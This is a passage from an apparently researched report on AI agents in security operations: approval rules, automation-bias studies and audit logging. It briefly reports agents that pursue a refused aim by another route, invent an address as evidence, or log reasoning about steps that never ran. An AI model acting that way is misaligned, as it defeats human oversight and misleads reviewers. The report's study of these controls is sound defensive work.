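which is about 75% for the laptop and 97% for the payment server. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence, but only 70% of the alerts it rates this way turn out to be real attacks. For the laptop, the comparison becomes $9,000 against $7,050, and the agent should have asked. Overconfidence costs more on the server. An agent that claims 99% would isolate it without asking, since $3,000 is less than $9,950. If the true figure is 90%, acting costs about $21,000 more on average than asking would have.

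A SOC can check for this by counting how many past alerts with a given confidence were real. Microsoft uses a similar measure in its Defender software, where at least 99% of the detections that can trigger automatic containment must be correct on real production data. Measured accuracy is far better evidence than a model's stated confidence, but it is an average, and the error rate can be much higher for a customer with unusual software.

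The other quantities can reverse the answer too. If T is 55, the average wait in Kohgadai's survey, the comparison for the payment server is $30,000 against $29,300, which leaves almost no case for asking. There is no case for asking if r falls below about 0.18, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds delay and prevents little. Here r may be lower than a SOC expects, because the evidence that misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer, as when a harmless payroll updater looks like malware to both.

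The rule assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate. Real attacks are more uneven, and ransomware may do little visible harm until it starts encrypting files. If the worst damage comes in the first minute, a ten-minute wait allows nearly all of it, and another ten minutes might add little more.

### The dispute over approval by default

People who want agents to act without approval point first to the attackers' speed. The consultant Robert Enderle says in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that "human response times are effectively obsolete." CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

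Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransomware doesn't necessarily follow that quickly. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in itself, so the hand-off is nearly immediate. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

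Many intruders are also in no hurry. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been in the network for four months, a ten-minute wait for approval probably won't matter. But a SOC often can't tell from a single alert which sort of intruder it is dealing with.

The other argument against approval is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they are asked so often. Most of the data come from coding assistants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most commands are safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes. Paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands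 early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Both blocking rates are below the 18% at which asking about the payment server stops being worthwhile, although approving a coding command is a different task from approving an isolation.

People also turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 105 of them human review was part of the problem. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect, so the user couldn't judge it properly.

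Written rules cannot easily replace approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who approved actions one by one with participants who wrote their own rules beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, even though the approvers let through about 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. The group with rules had only 16 people at that stage, and the gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points, but case-by-case approval clearly blocked more.

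*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests improving approval requests by showing whether anyone can undo the action. It also describes a user who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another route to the same end. In a SOC, an agent refused permission to isolate the payroll laptop might disable the payroll officer's account instead, so a refusal has to cover the aim as well as the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses two ways to ask less often: approving a whole plan at once, and having software screen actions so that people see only the risky ones. In May it described the second as still academic. By August, Anthropic had made a version of it the default on most of its plans, with software that blocks risky commands. Anthropic sells this product and ran much of the testing itself, yet it still advises people to review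 high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include isolating a payment server.

Supporters of requiring approval point to the damage that automated responses have already done. AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC* describes endpoint software that misidentified a customer's process-automation program as malware and shut it down before anyone had reviewed the case. The customer called the next morning to complain about the effects. The software wasn't a language-model agent, but an agent with the same permission could do the same.

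CSO Online describes a case from spring 2025 in which automation correctly identified an attack but still caused trouble. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Microsoft's Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

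*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) studied that case and then showed how an attacker could exploit the same mechanism. In a test network with 18 accounts, Enriquez imitated an attacker working on many accounts at once. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which left the network's main directory inaccessible. A high precision threshold offers little protection here, because the detections were correct and the containment itself did the damage. The approval rule also fails to prevent this if the agent applies it to one account at a time, because disabling a single account may look low-risk even when it is the last working administrator account.

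Microsoft had no comment on the research, but told CSO Online that customers should leave automatic containment on, because even a few minutes' delay can be harmful, and should exclude particular users or machines where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, says such tools are most useful to short-staffed security teams, but warns that they need careful tuning. The advice is sensible, though those teams are also the least likely to have time for the tuning.

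Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that existing rules assume a human decision-maker and don't settle who is responsible when an agent acts alone. They also see a disadvantage in waiting for better rules, since attackers face no comparable constraint. Naming a person in Zeltser's matrix settles who is responsible, at least inside an organisation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, likewise advises organisations in *Isolate Endpoints from Network CM0065* to decide in advance who has the authority for rapid containment.

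Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different actions in mind. The fatigue figures come from long streams of mostly harmless requests, while the worst shutdowns involve a few accounts and machines that many people depend on. An analyst who sees three requests a day, all about critical servers, has a better chance of reading them properly than one who sees 300. The stronger case is therefore for letting agents take minor, reversible actions alone and requiring approval for those that could cause serious disruption, provided someone is available to answer.

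### Alternatives to a yes-or-no gate

Approval is only one way to give a person control. The alternatives differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds.

| Control | When the agent acts | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | After a person agrees | The attack continues |
| Veto window | After a short, fixed wait | The agent acts |
| Timed containment | At once | The containment lapses |
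| Automatic rollback | At once | Software reverses the action if a set test fails |
| Emergency stop | At once | The agent carries on |

With a veto window, the agent announces an action and takes it unless someone objects in time. If the window for the payment server is two minutes and a reviewer sees half the notices in time, the veto window saves about $11,800 per alert compared with acting at once, using the earlier numbers. Ordinary approval saves about $21,000 if the answer takes ten minutes, but the veto window saves more once answers take longer than about half an hour. A SOC might therefore require approval during the day and use a veto window at night.

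With timed containment, the agent isolates the machine immediately, and the isolation ends after a set time unless a person confirms it. If the $500,000 for the payment server is the cost of a ten-hour outage, half an hour offline costs $25,000. On that assumption, compared with asking first, timed containment avoids $4,500 of expected damage during the ten-minute wait for approval and adds at most $1,500 for short, needless outages. It works less well when disconnecting the machine does most of the harm immediately, for instance by cutting off payments halfway through. The bigger danger is that nobody confirms a justified isolation and the attacker gets back in when it ends.

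Microsoft already sells a version of this. Defender's device isolation ends automatically after a set time, and an operator can lift it sooner. At the sales company QNET, Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert and stopped the attack there. The attacker had longer than 128 seconds, because the user had opened the malicious file before that alert. The feature covers workstations, where a mistaken isolation usually does less harm than on a server.

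Automatic rollback relies on a test that software can carry out. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one defending agent set a machine's firewall to block all traffic before adding the connections it meant to allow, and locked itself out. A timer that restored the old settings unless the agent could reconnect would have fixed this without human help. Software can't so easily test whether an attack is real. If it reconnected an isolated machine whenever card payments failed, an intruder might make payments fail on purpose. After a suspected false alarm, the support company in Mechdyne's *Rapid response to security incident* kept quarantined machines offline until the supplier confirmed the mistake.

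An emergency stop is most useful against an error that is spreading, like the one in Enriquez's test, but in that test the agent had also disabled the account of the administrator who might have stopped it. The stop should therefore work from an account that the agent can't change. Software can also pause the agent automatically, for example after it has disabled five accounts in ten minutes, and require approval before it disables any more. Staff have to know that the agent is the cause before they can stop it, so every disabled account and isolated machine should carry a notice that names the agent and the alert it was responding to.

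## Whether analysts correct the agent's mistakes

Approving an agent's actions or reviewing its verdicts protects a network only if the reviewer notices when the agent is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, makes reviewers less likely to notice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An analyst makes the first kind of error by isolating a healthy laptop because the agent called it compromised, and the second by overlooking an attack because the agent raised no concern.

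### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono works for Microsoft but recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, using screenshots, lists of links and cleaned attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four times as many points for correctly identifying an attack as for correctly identifying a harmless email.

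Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and had no help from the agent. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and the emails it had called malicious came first. The 59 in the "Blind" group saw the emails in that same order, with no sign that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, 11 of which were attacks, so Bono added false verdicts. To create a false "harmless" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a real attack and added an explanation that suited a similar harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.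 This mix imitates an agent that catches 80% of attacks and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, rates close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The Aware group read in its instructions that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct.

| Agent's verdict | What the email was | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An attack | 12% | 18% |
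| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | An attack | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict from the agent nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is between 56 answers and 52. The gap of 29 percentage points is still too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 46 points.

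Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the gap there was only 6 points. The evidence for this is weaker. The same calculation gives an interval from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so a substantial bias could have gone undetected. The time analysts took is more reassuring. Those with the agent spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and no longer on the whole task. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for 25 emails only if they are minutes.)

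The order of the emails may explain part of the 29-point gap. Analysts with the agent saw the wrongly cleared attack in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise all harmless, whereas the control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the analysts with the agent, but without the agent's verdicts. The Blind group's error rate would therefore separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

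Trusting the agent was also a sensible way to earn points. Of the 20 emails it cleared for each analyst, 19 were harmless, and analysts who saw its verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms among those 19. They also missed 0.29 more attacks on average, so trusting the agent is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms. The pay scheme gave an attack the same weight as four harmless emails, but a SOC would probably give it much more, since one successful phishing email can give an intruder a working password.

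### The case for leaving cleared emails unread

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts normally see only the ones it flags. Under this arrangement, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The 6.5 figure assumes a perfect agent and a queue in which about 12% of emails are attacks. With an agent that is 80% accurate, the figure is 5.0, and it falls to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are attacks.

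For analysts working with the agent, Bono calculates the number of attacks found per minute as

ρ = πα / T.

Here π is the share of flagged emails that are attacks, α is the share of those attacks that analysts confirm, and T is the average number of minutes per flagged email. The formula leaves out attacks that the agent clears, so an agent that missed half of all attacks could get the same score as one that missed none.

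Recall does count those attacks. The control group caught 79% of all attacks. Analysts who read only flagged emails would catch 88% with a perfect agent, but 70% with an agent that is 80% accurate. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that this last figure is 4 points below the control group's, which could be due to chance. The gain in speed is well established, but whether it comes without a loss of protection depends on how often the agent misses an attack.

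The trial's figures don't support Bono's argument that having people review cleared emails would add little protection, because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway. If the agent wrongly clears 20 attacks and nobody reviews cleared emails, all 20 get through. Reviewers who see the agent's verdict would miss about 9 of them, and analysts working without the agent would miss about 3.

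The better argument for leaving cleared emails unread is that it saves time. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are attacks, and the agent is 80% accurate. It flags 120 emails, including 96 attacks, and clears the other 880, including 24 attacks. At the speeds in the trial, analysts would need less than six hours to read the flagged emails and would find about 84 attacks, or one every four minutes. They would need another 26 hours to read the cleared emails with the verdicts visible and would find about 13 attacks, or one every two hours. With the verdicts hidden, they would find about 20 attacks in the cleared emails, but they would need 35 hours and raise about 300 false alarms instead of 120.

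Analysts should read the flagged emails first. Whether finding one more attack is worth two hours of work depends on what that attack could do. A SOC that doesn't have time to read every cleared email can review a random sample with the verdicts hidden. This won't catch most of the missed attacks, but it will show roughly how common they are. Hiding the verdicts matters because reviewers who can see them would miss nearly half of the errors they are supposed to count. A second analyst would need to check the emails that the first called malicious, since many of those would be false alarms.

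### Live tickets at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used an agent on real alerts. The fieldwork lasted 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts and built a ReAct agent, the Companion, around their work. For each alert, the agent looks up outside addresses in threat databases, finds which machine contacted them, and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts the report an analyst files when closing the ticket. All its tools are read-only, so it can't change the network.

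Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months. The researchers compared the agent's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts handled these tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of them.

| Part of the agent's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
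| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |

Analysts usually either filed the agent's draft nearly intact or wrote most of the report themselves. On 34 tickets they removed the agent's recommended action, often while keeping its evidence and analysis. They never added an action of their own or chose a stronger one than the agent had recommended.

The analysts used their own judgement, but nearly always to lower the agent's level of concern. They changed 36 verdicts, making 34 less serious and 2 more serious. Judging by the published counts, they also accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently checked them. The study therefore can't show whether these analysts would have caught an attack that the agent had dismissed, the kind of case in which Bono's analysts did worst.

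On seven tickets, the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One of these was a clear mistake by the agent. The alert's documentation linked to a known malware sample as background, and the agent reported finding that sample on the machine. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped the suspicious traffic.

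The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule, which fires when a machine contacts an address that looks like the default for Cloudflare's tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students at the university often run such tunnels, but the agent's tools did not contain this information. A scoped rule like the earlier one for student tunnels could provide it.

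On another tunnelling ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message of any kind on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

### Screenshots and personal prompts

At first, the agent reported its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, the analysts used the agent on only three of the tickets in the study.

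On 28 May the researchers added a tool that opens the web page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. Analysts already put such screenshots in their own reports. Analysts' use of the agent then rose from almost nothing to 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study, and they kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the later tickets. Other changes during those months may have contributed to the rise.

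Screenshots helped because the model could only write text, so it could invent a description of a lookup but not an image of the page. Analysts could see what the lookup had returned without repeating it. However, screenshots don't show whether the agent searched in the right places. If the only trace of an attack is in a log that the agent never opened, the verdict can be wrong even when every screenshot is genuine.

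Analysts could also write their own standing prompt, including the agent's order of work and the layout of its report. Banstola and colleagues found that the median similarity between the agent's draft and the final report was 98% when analysts used their own prompts and 70% with the original default. They interpret this as growing trust in an agent that analysts had shaped themselves. However, a revised default prompt that changed only the layout reached 94%. Much of the increase may therefore come from analysts getting the layout they prefer, which has little to do with whether the report's verdict is right.

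The three most frequent users reported that the agent saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. One of these users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The study has no controlled measurement of how long these tickets would have taken by hand.

Several features of the study probably made the analysts look more careful than they would be elsewhere. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the SOC. Use was voluntary, so analysts could avoid using the agent on tickets they expected it to handle badly. The agent was also an unofficial research tool, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may trust an officially approved product more. The researchers had built the agent they were evaluating, although they based their analysis on recorded drafts and tickets.

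### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both Bono's trial and the university study, analysts questioned the agent's alarms more than its "harmless" verdicts. The two studies are therefore more alike than they seem, although analysts appear to defer to the agent in Bono's trial and overrule it in the university study. One likely reason analysts question alarms more is that alarms give them work to do and a reason to look closer, whereas they can move on after a "harmless" verdict.

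Bono's trial is the better evidence on whether people catch attacks the agent missed, because Bono knew the right answer for every email. Banstola and colleagues had no independent record of which alerts were attacks, so they could not count the missed ones. They did observe real work, though, whereas the analysts in Bono's trial were judging another company's mail in an artificial setting.

Experience and familiar work seem to help people correct an AI's mistakes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found bias paid online workers to make unfamiliar judgments, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

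But experts also follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Bono's participants were also professionals, and nearly two-thirds of them had less than three years' experience.

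*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

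The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice rounds and background in AI. They suspect that military training explains it, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so training that makes analysts more sceptical of an agent's errors might not help them use its correct findings.

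More accurate agents may also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If this holds in a SOC, analysts may catch a smaller share of the attacks a better agent misses, even though it will miss fewer.

### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences. False alarms were the main complaint in earlier research on SOCs. These practitioners worried more about real attacks that a trusted model might dismiss, and one security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

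The interviewers asked the practitioners to rate five risks of language models, including hallucination and leaks of private data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. The interviewers may have influenced the ratings by choosing the list and describing over-reliance as something that may weaken human oversight. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output, which is better evidence because it concerns their own behaviour.

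One SOC manager explained how analysts might stop reviewing a model's work without ever deciding to. The model works well for a while, somebody skips a check because it's easier, and skipping becomes a habit without anyone noticing. Practitioners thought inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion make this lapse more likely. They also said that models can produce convincing arguments for wrong answers, and that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

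Most practitioners wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The two main studies partly support this, since analysts seem to examine a model's alarms more critically than its judgments that activity is harmless. But a model that raises too many alarms would bring back the alert fatigue that SOCs adopted it to reduce. Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought the model would most benefit junior staff, who are the least able to spot them.

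Nearly all the practitioners interviewed suggested having the model retrieve information from the SOC's own documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing this. Many said that experienced colleagues check the model's output, but the interviews did not measure how many errors those colleagues catch.

### Ways to make review more effective

A SOC can ask analysts to decide before they see the agent's verdict. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about the case before they can accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three of these measures failed.

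Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect experts either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, then received AI advice and could revise their answers. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

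If analysts in a SOC decide before seeing the agent's answer, they have to investigate every case themselves and lose most of the time the agent would save. Deciding first therefore makes more sense for a random sample of closed alerts and for cases where a mistake would do serious damage. Software can record the analyst's answer, reveal the agent's, and send any disagreement to a second analyst.

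Making the agent's evidence easy to check is more practical for routine alerts. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The university's screenshots meet this condition for individual lookups, but a long written argument does not if the analyst has to search the same logs again to verify it.

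Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested in *Show me the evidence* whether people look at evidence when it is easy to reach. They asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Two source documents were available on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources.

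Written explanations made people less likely to look at the evidence. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants used it 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made no clear difference. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many errors the evidence prevented. The results suggest that a SOC should show analysts the agent's evidence and keep the accompanying text short.

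The content of an explanation may also matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts using four kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A confidence score | 65% |
| A short written reason | 71% |
| The facts that would change the recommendation | 78% |
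| A confidence score, with a written reason on request | 82% |

The third kind might state that the alert would have lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. An analyst can check that one fact and see how much the priority depends on it. The difference between the top two results was not statistically significant, and novices tended to trust fluent written reasons too much. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and presents the results as preliminary. The study does not report how often the AI was wrong, so the scores may reflect how well people used good advice more than how well they caught bad advice.

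Explanations that help in a test may also make no difference in daily work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a security tool with built-in explanations that analysts seldom used and that did not improve their accuracy.

The agent's tone can influence reviewers too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh et al., 2025) studied 58 people who were not security professionals as they looked for phishing emails or network intrusions with a language model's help. The model improved their results overall, but they accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not they were correct. In pilot tests, models that agreed too easily with users had also biased the users' decisions, so the researchers instructed the models to reason independently. An analyst who suspects that an alert is harmless should likewise ask the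 agent what the evidence shows instead of asking whether it agrees.

Correcting the agent should take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work. If a SOC's software lets analysts close an alert with one click but requires a written justification to reopen it, they will probably leave more wrong verdicts uncorrected. Asking for a short reason both to close and to reopen an alert would remove the incentive to agree with the agent just to save effort.

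None of these designs is certain to work in a particular SOC, so managers should measure how many errors their own reviewers catch by planting known errors among real cases, as Bono did. The planted cases should include attacks that the agent has supposedly cleared, because missed attacks are the most dangerous errors and a test made up only of false alarms would not show whether reviewers catch them. Managers could also use the measured catch rate in the approval rule, although approving a containment action is a different task from classifying an email. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 36% and 64%, so detecting a small improvement would take many more cases.

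## What a log must record for a response to be audited

Planted errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but an auditor needs a record of the response itself to explain a real mistake that got through. In the payroll case, suppose the agent blocks the unfamiliar server at the firewall, and the server turns out to belong to the supplier of the new payroll package. The package has to contact that server before each pay run, so the run fails and the staff are paid a day late.

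A decision log is a record complete enough for an auditor to determine what the agent saw, which instructions and model version were in force, what the agent proposed, who or what allowed the block, and what happened next.

### The fields of a decision log

An invented entry for the wrongful block might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Alert 88213, laptop PAY-03. Entry written at 14:13:52, before the action. |
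| Evidence | Programs on PAY-03, last 24 hours: 212 records. Registration of the server's domain: 1 record. Other machines contacting the server, last 30 days: 0 records. Software inventory: search failed, access denied. |
| Instructions | Standing prompt, version 41. Rules, version 17. No retrieved notes and no live orders. |
| Model and tools | Exact dated version of the model; firewall tool, version 3.2 |
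| Proposal | Block 203.0.113.24 for all machines, with no end time |
| Stated reason | An unsigned program contacts a newly registered domain every 60 seconds. |
| Permission | Rule 12 allows the agent to block outside addresses. The policy software checked the rule at 14:13:52. No person approved the block. |
| Execution | The firewall applied the block at 14:13:54 as change F-5512. |
| Outcome | The pay run failed at 15:02. The duty analyst removed the block at 15:20 and marked the alert a false positive. |

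The execution and outcome rows come from later records, because a trustworthy log adds new records without editing old ones. The auditor can see from this entry that the agent failed to open the software inventory, where the payroll package might have appeared, and blocked the address anyway. Rule 12 also allowed the block to cover the whole company indefinitely. The SOC could fix the agent's access to the inventory, require approval when an important search fails, and give every automatic block an end time.

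If a log omits even one field, a whole class of rules can become impossible to check, however many events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can check mechanically. For example, if a SOC forbids its agent to block suppliers' addresses but the log omits the target of each block, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed. The right verdict is then "undecidable", because the missing field is not evidence either way.

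Nian and colleagues also found that existing tools rarely record retries and approvals as separate steps. If the policy software refuses to let the agent isolate a machine and the agent disables the user's account instead, a log of completed actions would omit the refusal. The log therefore needs an entry for every proposed action, including those the software or a person rejected.

A log should also show when each record was written, because a record written after an action can describe a permission check but can't prove that the check came first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that labels each record as written before, during or after the action. The format also has a field for the action the agent would have taken if a person had not overridden it, similar to the deviation log in CyberOps-Bots.

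The agent's own software often records human approvals, so a SOC should store them in a system that the agent can't write to. Each approval should also name the exact action and target. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window. However, the firm's policy requires that a separate authorisation server issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and that server's complete log contains no permission for this email. The email therefore broke the policy despite the user's confirmation.

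Standards for such logs are unfinished. Sharif's format is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. An IETF working group also has a draft on agents' identities and permissions, which lists seven minimum audit fields. Zhao points out that these include the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could show that the agent requested a firewall block but not which address the block was for.

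### Why the agent's reasoning is not enough

The auditor could answer few of their questions about the payroll block from a reasoning log. The log would probably contain the agent's account of the suspicious connections and its decision to block the server, but it would not reliably contain the prompt version, the rule that allowed the block or the firewall's response, because the model may never see them. The log may also describe steps that never happened. In the CAGE 4 exercise, about a fifth of the reasons that Castro and colleagues studied were probably given for analyses that the simulator had silently discarded.

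In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe an audit format in which each record contains the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval (including the request the approver saw), the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of its code, and any agent that delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, arguing that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that a model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

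A SOC's log should probably include the agent's stated reasons. The reason in the payroll entry shows which facts the agent presented as decisive, so the auditor knows what to check first. The log should keep that reason in a separate field from the evidence, labeled as the agent's account. Whether the account reflects what produced the decision is a separate problem, known as faithfulness.

Readers easily mistake the agent's account for evidence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models records of coding agents' work and asked what had gone wrong. The models named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs and quoted the passages they relied on. Software then identified the source of each passage. Between 41% and 69% of the quotations came from sources other than the agent's own words, such as tool output. The models overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage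 points. If the log labelled each passage as written by the agent, a tool or a person, reviewers would not have to guess.

### How PocketAgents checks a report before acting

*PocketAgents*, by Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), describes a defensive system that builds much of this record into how its agents act. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest lists the alerts that start the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain, its model, and its search limits. The prompt explains how to investigate. The context file gives local facts, such as trusted parts of the network and the services that machines normally use. A reviewer can compare two versions of these files to see how the agent's permissions or instructions have changed.

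When an alert arrives, ordinary software selects the matching agent. The agent has no command-line access and can search one read-only store of logs. The manifest caps the number of searches and the number of records each search returns. If a search matches too many records, the agent has to request a summary, such as connections grouped by program and destination. The software saves every search and result.

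The agent must finish with a typed report, meaning one with named fields that each hold a fixed kind of value. One field states whether the agent has confirmed an attack, and others give the target and the evidence. The design then calls for three checks:

1. The report has the required format.
2. The manifest permits the requested action.
3. Every target in the report appears in the records that the agent retrieved.

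The third is a grounding check. In the version Barbieri and colleagues tested, the software made the first two checks before acting, but the researchers checked grounding only after each run. The system would therefore have blocked an address even if an agent had invented it.

Eighteen trials ran on a simulated company network, with an attack modelled on those of the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for machines receiving commands from an attacker's server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. The only response either agent could request was a network block.

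| Outcome class | Meaning | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Valid block | The software accepted the report and applied the block | 13 |
| Format failure | The final answer contained no usable report | 4 |
| No action | A valid report did not confirm an attack | 1 |
| Unsupported action | The manifest did not permit the requested action | 0 |
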